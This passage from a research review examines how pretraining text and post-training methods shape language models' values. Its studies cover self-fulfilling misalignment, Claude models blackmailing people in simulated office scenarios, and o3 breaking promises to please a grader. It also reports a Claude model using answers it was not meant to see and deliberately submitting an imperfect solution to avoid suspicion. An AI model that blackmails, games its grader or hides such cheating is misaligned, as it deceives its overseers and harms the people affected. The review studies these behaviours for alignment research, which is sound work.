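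Khan and colleagues also varied the format of ordinary survey questions by reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey. Two researchers could therefore ask the same model the same questions in different formats and conclude that it resembles different countries.

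Indirect tests had the same problem. In one, models compared job applicants' cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist. Changing the number of points on the rating scale significantly affected the ratings on five of six cultural dimensions, and asking the model to explain its reasoning before rating affected three.

This seems to contradict Mazeika and colleagues, who found that utilities barely changed when they altered the phrasing, punctuation or option labels, or put the question after long passages of computer code. But they correlated whole rankings of very different outcomes, from an asteroid impact to falling poverty, and such rankings can change little despite a lot of noise. Differences between countries are much smaller, so the same noise can hide or reverse them. Forced choice appears fairly reliable for large differences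 in preference and unreliable for small ones. The ranking of lives by nationality falls somewhere in between. It reappeared on the four-point scale but disappeared once the model could answer that it had no preference.

### Whether the preferences guide behaviour

Even a stable preference may not affect what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) measured the preferences of seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with 94% accuracy on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The model had ranked that outcome either high or low. A panel of three language models compared the entries without seeing what was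 at stake.

| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Extra plea to do well, against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't lead to better work than no prize. The models could do better, since a simple plea improved their entries. They also wrote worse entries when the prize was harmful, so they took some account of what it was, which weakens the objection that they didn't believe in the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences don't work like desires.

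That seems right for effort but may not hold for choices and advice. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences showed up in their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A model that ranks one charity above another might therefore recommend the first more often without working harder for it.

The values a model appears to have also depend on how they are measured. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) has models choose between actions with uncertain outcomes and infers from these choices how they weigh one kind of mistake against another. The inferred preferences described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. A series of realistic cases would therefore probably show how a medical assistant weighs a missed illness against a false alarm better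 than a direct question would.

### Which values are over- and under-represented

The most certain conclusion is that online text is skewed. People who are offline, write in less common languages or rarely write contribute little to it, whatever filter a developer uses. It is also fairly likely that models' answers have been closer to those of Americans and people in culturally similar countries, because random effects of question format would tend to weaken the correlation across 65 countries rather than create it. But that correlation dates from 2023, so it provides little evidence of how strong the tendency is in 2026 models.

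The evidence suggests, with some reservations, that models lean left of the American centre politically. On 150 policy proposals, Mazeika and colleagues found most models close together on the left. However, they compared the models with politicians simulated by Llama 3.3 70B, not with real survey respondents. In Santurkar and colleagues' study, base models leaned differently from models trained on human feedback, so the lean can't be explained only by who writes online. The evidence on religion conflicts. Some older models gave conservative answers, while GPT-4o appeared to value atheists' lives above Christians' lives.

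We are much less certain which nationalities a model values most, because the answer depends heavily on whether the model is allowed to decline to choose. We can't tell from these results whether a model would sacrifice Americans in a real decision.

A model may under-represent minority opinions whichever way it leans. If 60% of people favour one answer and a model gives that answer every time, it never presents the views of the other 40%. The convergence between large models makes this worse, because another developer's model may omit the same views.

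A model can also take a side where people are divided. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, asked a panel of 23 experts to rate 48 principles for using AI in teaching, and they reached consensus on about 60% of them. He turned the principles into 144 scenarios and had GPT-5.1 make 102,960 forced choices between them. The choices were 99.78% transitive and largely matched the experts' views where there was consensus. GPT-5.1 still had clear preferences where the experts disagreed. For example, it favoured emotionally responsive teaching, although only one of the 17 experts in the final round wanted AI systems to provide emotional support directly without also referring students to people. The comparison is inexact because the experts rated principles while the model chose between scenarios, and the study covers only one model and one small panel.

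## How changing the pretraining text changes behaviour

Online text over-represents some people and some kinds of conduct, but we can't infer from this alone how much of a model's behaviour comes from the text. If a model trained on many stories about rebellious robots resists shutdown more than another model does, the cause may be the stories, or it may be a difference in size or post-training. Newer models are trained on more text about AI than older ones, because people now write more about it, but they also differ from older models in nearly everything else. Examining the inside of a single model doesn't settle the question either. Vetter and colleagues found the web documents that most strongly activate harmful features, but couldn't show that the models had learned the features from those documents.

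Researchers can get better evidence from a controlled experiment, in which they train several models from scratch with the same network design, amount of text and post-training, and change only part of the text. If the finished models behave differently, the text is the likely cause. It can still be hard to tell which change in the text mattered. Removing pages about murderous robots, for example, also removes whatever else those pages contain, and the researchers have to put other text in their place. Training also involves chance, so ideally they would train each version several times and check that the versions differ from each other by more than the repeats do.

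### Four models and what they read about AI

In January 2026, Tice and colleagues published what they describe as the first controlled study of how text about AI systems affects a model's behaviour. Much of that text is gloomy, including science fiction about machines that turn on their makers and technical papers on how an AI system might deceive its developers. A model could learn from such text to expect AI systems to behave badly, and then behave badly itself because it is playing the role of an AI system. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment, a term they take from a 2025 essay by Alex Turner.

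A base model learns an alignment prior, which is the spread of well-behaved and badly behaved actions it produces when it continues text as a given persona, such as an AI assistant. We can picture this prior as an average over the kinds of AI system the model has read about, like the average over Alice and Carol in the bar. Suppose there are only two kinds, rebels that take the bad action 80% of the time and loyal helpers that take it 10% of the time (the numbers are invented). If the model expects both equally often, it takes the bad action 45% of the time. If new text lowers the expected share of rebels to 10%, the figure falls to 17%.

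The researchers trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The first model got the ordinary text. For the second, a keyword filter dropped every page that named an AI company or a fictional machine such as HAL 9000, or that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". The filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining text, and the researchers filled the gap by repeating other pages. The third and fourth models got the ordinary text with about 1% synthetic documents added, which described AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's.

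The test has 4,174 two-choice scenarios, of which 2,671 came from articles, blog posts and podcasts about AI safety. For each of these, the researchers used language models to write about 2,800 documents in which an AI system chose well in a similar situation, and about as many in which it chose badly. The documents were news stories, research papers, textbook chapters or film plots. The researchers generated none for the other 1,503 scenarios, which came from textbooks, so that they could see whether any effect would carry over.

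The table shows how often each model picked the bad action. The last column covers the first group of scenarios after all the models had the same post-training, with a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) telling the model it is a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Training text | Base model, topics with added documents | Base model, held-out topics | After post-training |
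|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

With two options, a model that picks at random scores 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% is closer to random choice than to a preference for misconduct. That model also had the strongest tendency to pick an option by its position, which pulls any score towards 50%. The 51% for the model with bad examples is also close to chance, so it doesn't show a preference for misconduct. On the held-out topics, the bad examples made no difference.

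Better evidence of self-fulfilling misalignment comes from extra versions of the model that got the bad documents only late in training. The model chose the bad action 67% of the time when the documents came only in midtraining, and 74% of the time when they came in a short extra phase at the end. On the held-out topics, it did so 60% and 68% of the time, respectively.

### Adding good examples and removing bad ones

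Adding examples of AI systems behaving well to the unfiltered text lowered the rate of bad choices by 36 percentage points, while removing discussion of AI lowered it by only 14. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model improved less because its training text rarely showed an AI system making an important decision, so it learned little about what such a system should do. The added examples often describe an AI system that considers the bad action and explains why it rejects it. A personality test supports this explanation. On questions about manipulative, narcissistic and psychopathic behaviour, the filtered base model scored worse than the unfiltered one and closer to random guessing.

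The comparison isn't entirely fair to filtering. The added documents covered the same situations as the test, whereas the filter also removed a lot of harmless text. For example, it dropped a podcast excerpt that mostly advertised a networking course, apparently because a guest had mentioned "genocidal conflict" between humans and another intelligent species. A filter that removed only stories of AI misconduct might do better. When the researchers combined the two methods, the base model's rate fell from 9% to 4%, but after post-training the gap was smaller, at 9% against 7%.

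The kind of good example also mattered. In another version, the researchers added public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI character, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. These stories came to about 880 million tokens, more than the targeted documents in the same phase of training, but they were much less effective. Stories spend many words on scenery and other characters, and a companion like Huck's has few chances to deceive its developers. Even the targeted documents hardly changed the model's broader personality, such as how outgoing or conscientious it appeared. They seem to have taught the model how an AI system behaves in a certain type of situation more than they improved its character.

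### When bad text helps

The model with bad examples had the worst score before post-training, but afterwards it did better than the unfiltered model (21% against 34%). Without the system prompt, the gap was smaller (27% against 35%).

Tice and colleagues connect this with 2025 findings by two teams, led by Maini and by Li, that including some toxic text in pretraining can make models safer. A model trained on plenty of abusive text can represent abuse as a distinct kind of text, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress abuse without also suppressing ordinary bluntness. A model trained on very little may not distinguish the two.

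This explanation might be right about abuse, but it only partly fits the experiment. The late versions had also read many bad examples, and after post-training they chose the bad action 42% and 43% of the time, more often than the unfiltered model. The bad documents helped only when they were present throughout pretraining. The score of the model trained that way fell sharply at the start of midtraining, before any post-training and while it was still reading the same share of bad documents. The researchers found no obvious mistake in their set-up and have no explanation for the drop. They trained each version only once, so chance may have played a part, and it would be rash for a developer to add bad examples to the training text on this evidence.

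A much smaller experiment suggests that the effect of bad pretraining data depends on what the model is learning. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 on artificial strings of symbols. Each string belonged to a topic and came with a task that had two acceptable answers, for example the last item in the string or the first. The researchers arbitrarily called one answer bad. They varied the share of bad answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%, then trained the model to give good answers on every topic and task, and finally fine-tuned it on bad answers for a single topic and task.

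On the easiest task, the bad answers spread to other topics at a rate of 15–18%, whatever the model had seen in pretraining. On the hardest task, the rate rose from about 7% to 15% as the share of bad pretraining data increased. Askin and colleagues suggest that a model uses the same computation across topics for tasks it has learned well, so a change on one topic affects the others regardless of pretraining. But nothing in this artificial world is harmful, and a real model also learns what cruelty or deception means. The result mainly suggests that no single number will describe how much bad pretraining text matters.

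### Limits of the test

The scenarios can't show how a model would act during long, real tasks, and models of this size aren't capable enough to be tested on such tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios in both groups, and the bad option usually gives the AI system more power, resources or safety from shutdown. A model could do well on the held-out topics by learning to pick whichever option has the AI system defer to its developers, which would be useful but narrower than having good values.

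The reported margins of error come from wording and ordering the questions in eight ways, not from repeating the training. Other researchers could repeat the main comparison for roughly $35,000 per model, but none appear to have published a repeat.

With the same system prompt, two ordinary models, Olmo 2 7B and Olmo 3 7B, chose the bad action 8% and 13% of the time, respectively. Neither was trained on the special documents, but both had more extensive training than the experimental models. Developers can therefore also reach the 9% achieved with good examples by other means. The experiment still shows that the text made a difference when other conditions were equal, but it does not show how much the text would add to a full commercial training process.

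The good examples lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by only two to four percentage points, but they did not protect against emergent misalignment. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four became broadly misaligned.

### Learning from descriptions

Most of what a model reads about AI assistants describes them rather than showing their answers. Suppose many articles mention that a certain company's assistant always answers in German, but none quotes an answer. A model later asked to answer as this assistant may do so in German, although it has never seen an example. Researchers call this out-of-context learning, because the model applies a statement from its training in a context where the statement doesn't appear.

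A description of an assistant's behaviour can apply to far more situations than a demonstration. A thousand German answers about cooking don't establish which language the assistant uses for questions about tax, whereas the statement "always answers in German" does. But a model may learn the description only as a fact, and could then correctly report, in English, that the assistant answers in German.

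Documents describing a model's intended behaviour can determine how it interprets ambiguous fine-tuning examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a Model Spec, a developer's written account of how its model should behave, before fine-tuning them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which Model Spec the earlier documents had discussed. An assistant that declines an expensive purchase, for example, may be frugal or may dislike the seller, and the earlier documents can make one explanation more plausible than the other.

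Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how robust this effect is. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher picks one of five ships for a trading run. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. In later tests where the two conflicted, a model with about 110 billion parameters followed the charter 90% of the time if it had been trained on the charter documents, and chose profit 92% of the time if it had been trained on the profit documents.

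The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher clearly acted on the opposite motive. Although the documents had totalled 190 million tokens, the charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit only 46% of the time. In conversation, the charter model could still state the rules and endorsed them about as often as before, so talking to it would not have revealed the change.

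General descriptions also did a poor job of teaching rules that the fine-tuning examples left out. The researchers demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses in fine-tuning. Training on documents about the charter raised the rate at which the large model followed the other two from 19% to 53%, and for a smaller model from 26% to 37%. Those documents included stories of dispatchers following the two clauses, and the gains shrank when the researchers replaced the stories with general descriptions.

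This is a demanding test because the charter was new to the model. Honesty and kindness appear throughout the pretraining text, in both descriptions and examples, so a few contrary examples might weaken them less. Still, a clear example of what the assistant does seems to influence a model much more than a page describing what the assistant is like.

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) got a more favourable result for documents. They further trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic reports and policy papers in which AI systems care about animal welfare and this leads to good outcomes. None of the documents told the model to care about animals. On 26 questions about topics such as farming, wildlife and research, this model scored 77%, compared with 40% for one trained on questions with compassionate answers. Its answers about people also became more compassionate.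 But its advantage over the other model disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples.

The comparison was uneven, because the document model trained on about 5.1 million relevant tokens and the other model on only about 0.2 million. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also both wrote the documents and graded the answers, so its grading may have favoured its own phrasing. The quick loss contrasts with Tice and colleagues' models, which kept their differences through a further 700 million tokens of training on code and quiz questions. Those models were trained on about a thousand times as much synthetic text, and it was included from the start of training, so it isn't surprising that the effect lasted longer.

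### Use at Anthropic

Anthropic now trains its Claude models on documents of this kind, and its experiments provide some of the missing evidence on agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people in simulated office scenarios. They concluded that the safety part of post-training, which then consisted mostly of chats, hadn't covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. It treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story, in which an AI system might well turn to blackmail. In a related test on sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI system in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

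To change these expectations, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have, and on stories about AI systems that live up to it. With a large enough collection, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. They expect more documents to lower the rate further, and report that the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning.

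Stories worked at Anthropic but not for Tice and colleagues. Model size may explain the difference, because a model needs some ability to generalise from a fictional AI system's decent behaviour in one setting to the right decision in another. Tice and colleagues suspected that their models were too small to do this.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that training text reduced misconduct more when it gave reasons. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined temptations much like those in the test lowered the average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant's answers also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3%. This is consistent with Baines and colleagues' findings, since the best answers both demonstrated the behaviour and explained it. It may also explain why Tice and colleagues' documents were effective, since they too covered why the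 AI system had rejected the alternative.

These are a developer's reports about its own models, and the experiments trained existing models further on the documents instead of training new ones from scratch. Claude's safety training also changed in several other ways at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the improvement in released models comes from the documents. Baines and colleagues caution that their methods may differ from those of leading companies, and conclude that the public evidence doesn't show that such documents can solve the central difficulties of aligning powerful systems.

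### Whether the text has to come early

If documents work nearly as well when added at the end of pretraining as when spread throughout it, developers can add them to a model they already have. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding 500 million tokens of good examples in a final phase led to the same 9% after post-training as spreading eleven times as many over all of training. Adding the examples only in midtraining led to 14%.

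*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reaches a different conclusion. The study trained three-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, with short comments inserted into about 10% of the documents. In each comment, the future assistant reflects in the first person on the preceding text, in light of a written constitution. After an abusive passage, for instance, it might say which principle the passage violates. About half of the annotated text was harmful, and the rest was harmless. One model got these comments from the start of training, and another got them only at the end.

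Both models then had the same post-training and faced moral dilemmas that their training had never targeted. In one, an AI system discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or take the risky option of hiding them. The model with early comments chose risky options about 19 percentage points less often than the model with late comments, and 18 points less often than a model with no comments. With smaller models and a fifth of the text, these gaps had been only about four and two points. Early comments also changed the model's top values from learning and creativity to truthfulness and justice. Late comments worked at least as well as early ones in helping the model resist users' attempts to trick it into harmful answers.

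The two studies may disagree because they tested different things. The documents Tice and colleagues added late in training described the kind of decision the model was later tested on, and a model can learn that quickly. Learning to apply general principles to unfamiliar dilemmas may take longer training on many kinds of text. But both studies used small models that chose between written options, and neither repeated its main training runs.

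The early advantage on the dilemmas also depended on the example answers in post-training being in the same reflective voice as the comments. With ordinary answers to the same questions, most of the advantage was lost. In one test, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited particular articles of the constitution. The model with early comments still cited those articles at 21% of its usual rate. These citations must come from pretraining, though citing a principle is easier than acting on it.

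The comments also had to be in the first person. Third-person comments and plain summaries hardly improved how well the smaller models followed the constitution. A first-person comment is close to a demonstration because it shows the assistant judging something, whereas a summary only adds information about the document.

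## What post-training changes and what it leaves in place

Tice and colleagues' models still differed after identical post-training. How much post-training can change a model's values depends partly on the method, because example answers, preference comparisons and reinforcement learning each give the model different information.

### What each step can teach

Suppose a user asks whether a city should ban cars from its centre, and the example answer lists points for and against. Training on this example raises the probability of every token in the answer, so the model learns to stay neutral on such questions as well as to write clear lists, even if the developers only cared about clarity.

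A preference comparison teaches only through the difference between two answers. Developers can train a reward model on such comparisons and use its scores for reinforcement learning. A penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its starting version, the reference. The best possible model under this penalty is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where r is the reward for answer y to request x, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

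Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It solves this equation for r, so that the reward depends on how far the model has moved from the reference. Z is the same for both answers to a request and cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. With y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one, the loss is

L = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] )

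where σ turns any number into a probability. Before training, both ratios are 1, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer while halving that of the other, the loss falls to 0.22.

In reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, a program scores the model's output, for example by running its code or comparing its answer with the right number. Nobody has to write the behaviour that scores well, or even think of it. A trick that passes the check gets the same score as an honest solution.

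### Where a model's stances come from

In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues followed the first two steps of post-training in four base models, two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models with three to eight billion parameters. They asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. They defined a model's value on a topic as its average probability of taking each stance.

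Training on example answers changed these stances quickly. When the smaller Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and roughly peaked after 9% of the training. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers, hardly changed the neutral share but raised the supportive share by 15 points. The neutrality in the WildChat case probably came from GPT-3.5, which often avoided taking sides. One model's post-training can thus affect the values of another model trained on its answers.

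The researchers then trained the models on two common preference collections, using DPO, a variant called SimPO, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses a reward model and reinforcement learning. They report minimal to no drift. For one of the collections, UltraFeedback, they give these changes in the share of supportive answers, in percentage points:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
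| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

"Minimal" seems too strong for the changes on climate change. Still, most of the shifts are much smaller than the one from WildChat.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small shifts to a small value gap, meaning that the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same stance and differ in style or tone. The probability of an answer is the probability of its stance times the probability of its wording given that stance. If both answers support immigration, the probability of supporting it appears in both terms of the DPO loss and cancels. The loss then rewards better wording but does not depend on how often the model supports immigration. In a real network, a change in wording can still affect the stance. For example, a preference for definite answers might make neutral ones rarer.

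To test their explanation, the researchers had another model write 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO raised the share of supportive answers on immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15. When the opposing answers were preferred, DPO shifted the model only partway. PPO had almost no effect in either case, apparently because it penalizes moving away from the reference model, since a weaker penalty allowed more drift. The small value gap therefore explains only part of the result.

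The study starts after pretraining, so it doesn't show that example answers matter more than pretraining does.

### Reward models with values of their own

A reward model is usually a language model that developers have retrained to give scores, so it may carry over values from its own pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models built on either Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. They compared the ranks of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success", with those of words associated with communion, such as "friends".

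The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The difference was medium-sized and reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. An earlier comparison looked at two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based one scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based one scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

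To find the source of the difference, Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that the underlying language models assigned to such words, and found the same split in both the instruction-tuned and base versions. They also calculated the reward that would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model. By the equation above, this is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, up to a constant and a scale. They weighted it so that words neither model would produce didn't count. In all 21 pairs of instruction-tuned models they compared, this reward was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love".

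Preference data reduced the difference. When the researchers trained Llama and Gemma reward models on identical data, the gap between them was widest at the beginning and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Removing most of the gap took about 100,000 comparisons. The same amount did not close the gap between a Qwen-based model and the other two. Two reward models that other researchers had trained by a different method still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons.

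This matters because developers use reward models to correct language models. Suppose a model is three times as likely to answer "freedom" as "love", and a reward model with the same origin scores "freedom" one point higher. With β = 1, the equation turns the 3:1 ratio into about 8:1. The penalty for moving away from the reference model preserves the original preference for "freedom", and the reward strengthens it.

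One-word answers are a narrow test, though the differences held across 54 versions of the questions. The experiment traces the values to the base models, but not necessarily to human text. Llama and Gemma differ in their data, filters and training methods, and the experiment doesn't show which of these led Llama to favour freedom and Gemma to favour love.

### Honesty and tact

If a friend asks how you like their awful cake, you may have to choose between honesty and kindness. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, used a formula from research on human politeness to measure how models make this choice. It scores each possible remark as

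U = ω_inf · U_inf + ω_soc · U_soc + ω_pre · U_pre

U_inf is high if the listener can work out the speaker's real opinion from the remark, and U_soc is high if the remark makes the listener feel good. U_pre is high if the remark makes the speaker appear to have the intended balance of honesty and kindness. The researchers gave models short scenes with eight possible remarks and inferred from the models' choices how much weight they gave each term. People who try to be both informative and kind tend to call a one-star cake "not amazing", which spares the baker's feelings but still hints at their real opinion.

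The researchers trained a Qwen and a Llama model on two preference collections, with DPO and with PPO, and measured during training how much weight each model put on information and on the listener's feelings. The largest changes came in the first quarter of preference training. Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did, with either collection and either method. The collection that emphasises harmlessness led to more weight on the listener's feelings, but training on the same collection didn't make the two models alike. Under PPO, however, the balance that the models tried to project ended up at a similar level in all four combinations of model and collection.

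Murthy and colleagues conclude that the base model and its pretraining data may matter more than the preference data or the method. But both models had already gone through their developers' instruction training, so the lasting difference could come from that training instead. Christian and colleagues' evidence is stronger on this point because they also examined the base models.

Large early changes during preference training need not contradict *Value Drifts*, because the two studies measured different things. If preferred and rejected answers differ mainly in tone, preference training should affect a model's tact more than its views on immigration.

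The resulting balance is also easy to change with a prompt. *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy and Qian, 2025) reports that prompting commercial models to be informative or to make someone feel good shifted the balance further than the same goals did in people.

### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that models tend to revert to their pretraining behaviour when trained further, a tendency they call elasticity. Their argument treats a language model as a text compressor, since a model that predicts text well can give likely tokens shorter codes. A model of limited size that has to compress two collections of text saves the most space by fitting the larger one well. Ji and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that when such a model is trained on a little new data, its fit to each collection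 worsens at a rate roughly inversely proportional to the collection's size. If the pretraining text is 10,000 times as large as the post-training data, the model's fit to the post-training data should worsen about 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining text.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned three Llama models on example answers and saved copies at three points. They then trained earlier copies on answers from later ones, and later copies on answers from earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only barely (0.1719 against 0.1721). This could mean that the models resist moving away from pretraining, or that the earlier copies' answers were easier to predict.

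In another experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but a few unsafe examples made them less safe than the others. The drop then slowed. The initial drop was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining, although the largest model they compared had only seven billion parameters. They acknowledge that they haven't tested elasticity systematically throughout pretraining and post-training.

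Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain the fast reversal without a special pull towards pretraining. In their analysis, the effect of fine-tuning has two parts, one from the new examples and one from the model's current behaviour. In the simplest case, the second part is proportional to

−p Σ aᵢ² + (1 − p) Σ bᵢ²

p is the probability that the model gives a well-behaved answer, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the probabilities of each next token in well-behaved and badly behaved answers, respectively. Each sum is larger when the model has fewer ways of continuing. If both sums are 0.5, a model with p = 0.9 gets a push of −0.4, towards bad behaviour, and one with p = 0.1 gets a push of +0.4, towards good behaviour. A thoroughly misaligned model should therefore be as easy to reverse as a thoroughly aligned one, whatever it learned in pretraining.

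Huang and colleagues also found that when fine-tuning removed a model's good behaviour, the model regained it faster than it had first learned it. Earlier post-training evidently still affects the model after the behaviour is gone, which a pull towards pretraining alone doesn't explain.

A different objection comes from *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), which reports that fine-tuning substantially damages abilities from pretraining unless developers mix in old text or text the model generated itself. This finding is compatible with elasticity, which only implies that the effects of pretraining fade more slowly than those of post-training. But a strong pull back to pretraining should make such precautions less necessary.

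*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models learned an artificial grammar and then trained on sequences that avoided some of its rules. The models soon stopped using those rules in their own output, but they could still use them to predict sequences that followed them. That ability faded only after much longer fine-tuning. An assistant that no longer writes abuse may likewise still represent abuse in detail, so a little training could bring the behaviour back even if the model has no tendency to return to it.

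The evidence supports the claim that light post-training is easy to undo, but it doesn't show that models post-trained for as long as recent commercial ones return to their pretraining values.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Human text describes many people who work to get good grades rather than to learn the subject, so a base model already has the idea of pleasing an examiner. Reinforcement learning then shows the model which of its own attempts graders reward, which it could not learn from the text. A model that learns to work out what a grader will reward can use the same strategy on very different tasks.

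Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The study is by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. It defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe directly because a model aiming to please its grader and one aiming to do what its developers intend behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

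The researchers therefore fine-tuned two copies of the same model on different synthetic documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other's said the reverse. The researchers kept these claims out of the prompt because the model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The researchers ran this experiment on early and late versions of the model from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

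| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version had broken the promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards finishing, so that claim did not make it dishonest. Reading the opposite claim made it honest, which suggests that its honesty depended on what it thought would score well.

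Other tests used harmless choices of programming style, such as which quotation marks to use. On average across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers. Its behaviour changed much less when the choice did not involve the grader. In a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

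This is good evidence that reward-seeking can become a general disposition, since the models applied it to preferences the researchers had made up. The early and late versions of o3 also had the same pretraining, so pretraining can't explain the increase by itself. But the trend was stronger on some tests than on others, and a model may seek reward in tasks that resemble its training without doing so in ordinary conversation. The results also don't show how the released o3 behaves, because the tested versions had no safety training.

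Developers have reported similar behaviour in their largest models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the company's published reports on its models. Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their work accordingly. A Claude Mythos model gained access to answers it wasn't supposed to see and submitted a deliberately imperfect solution to avoid suspicion. These examples show that the behaviour occurs in models of this size, but not how common it is.

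### Whether human-like character weakens

A student might make a few mistakes on purpose to hide cheating, so a model can become more reward-seeking without becoming less human in character. It could even be taking on a human character from the training text, one who cares mainly about grades.

The best evidence that post-training makes models less like people comes from psychology experiments. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) built Psych-201, a larger successor to the dataset behind Centaur, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. They measured how well Qwen, Llama and Olmo models predicted these responses before and after post-training. Base models did better in almost every comparison. The average gaps were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. Telling a model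 a participant's age, nationality and similar details made almost no difference.

Among instruction-tuned Qwen models, the gap grew from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.13 and 0.16 over four generations, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people. More reinforcement learning could explain the growing gap, but the study didn't vary it separately, and newer generations also differ in data and other training methods.

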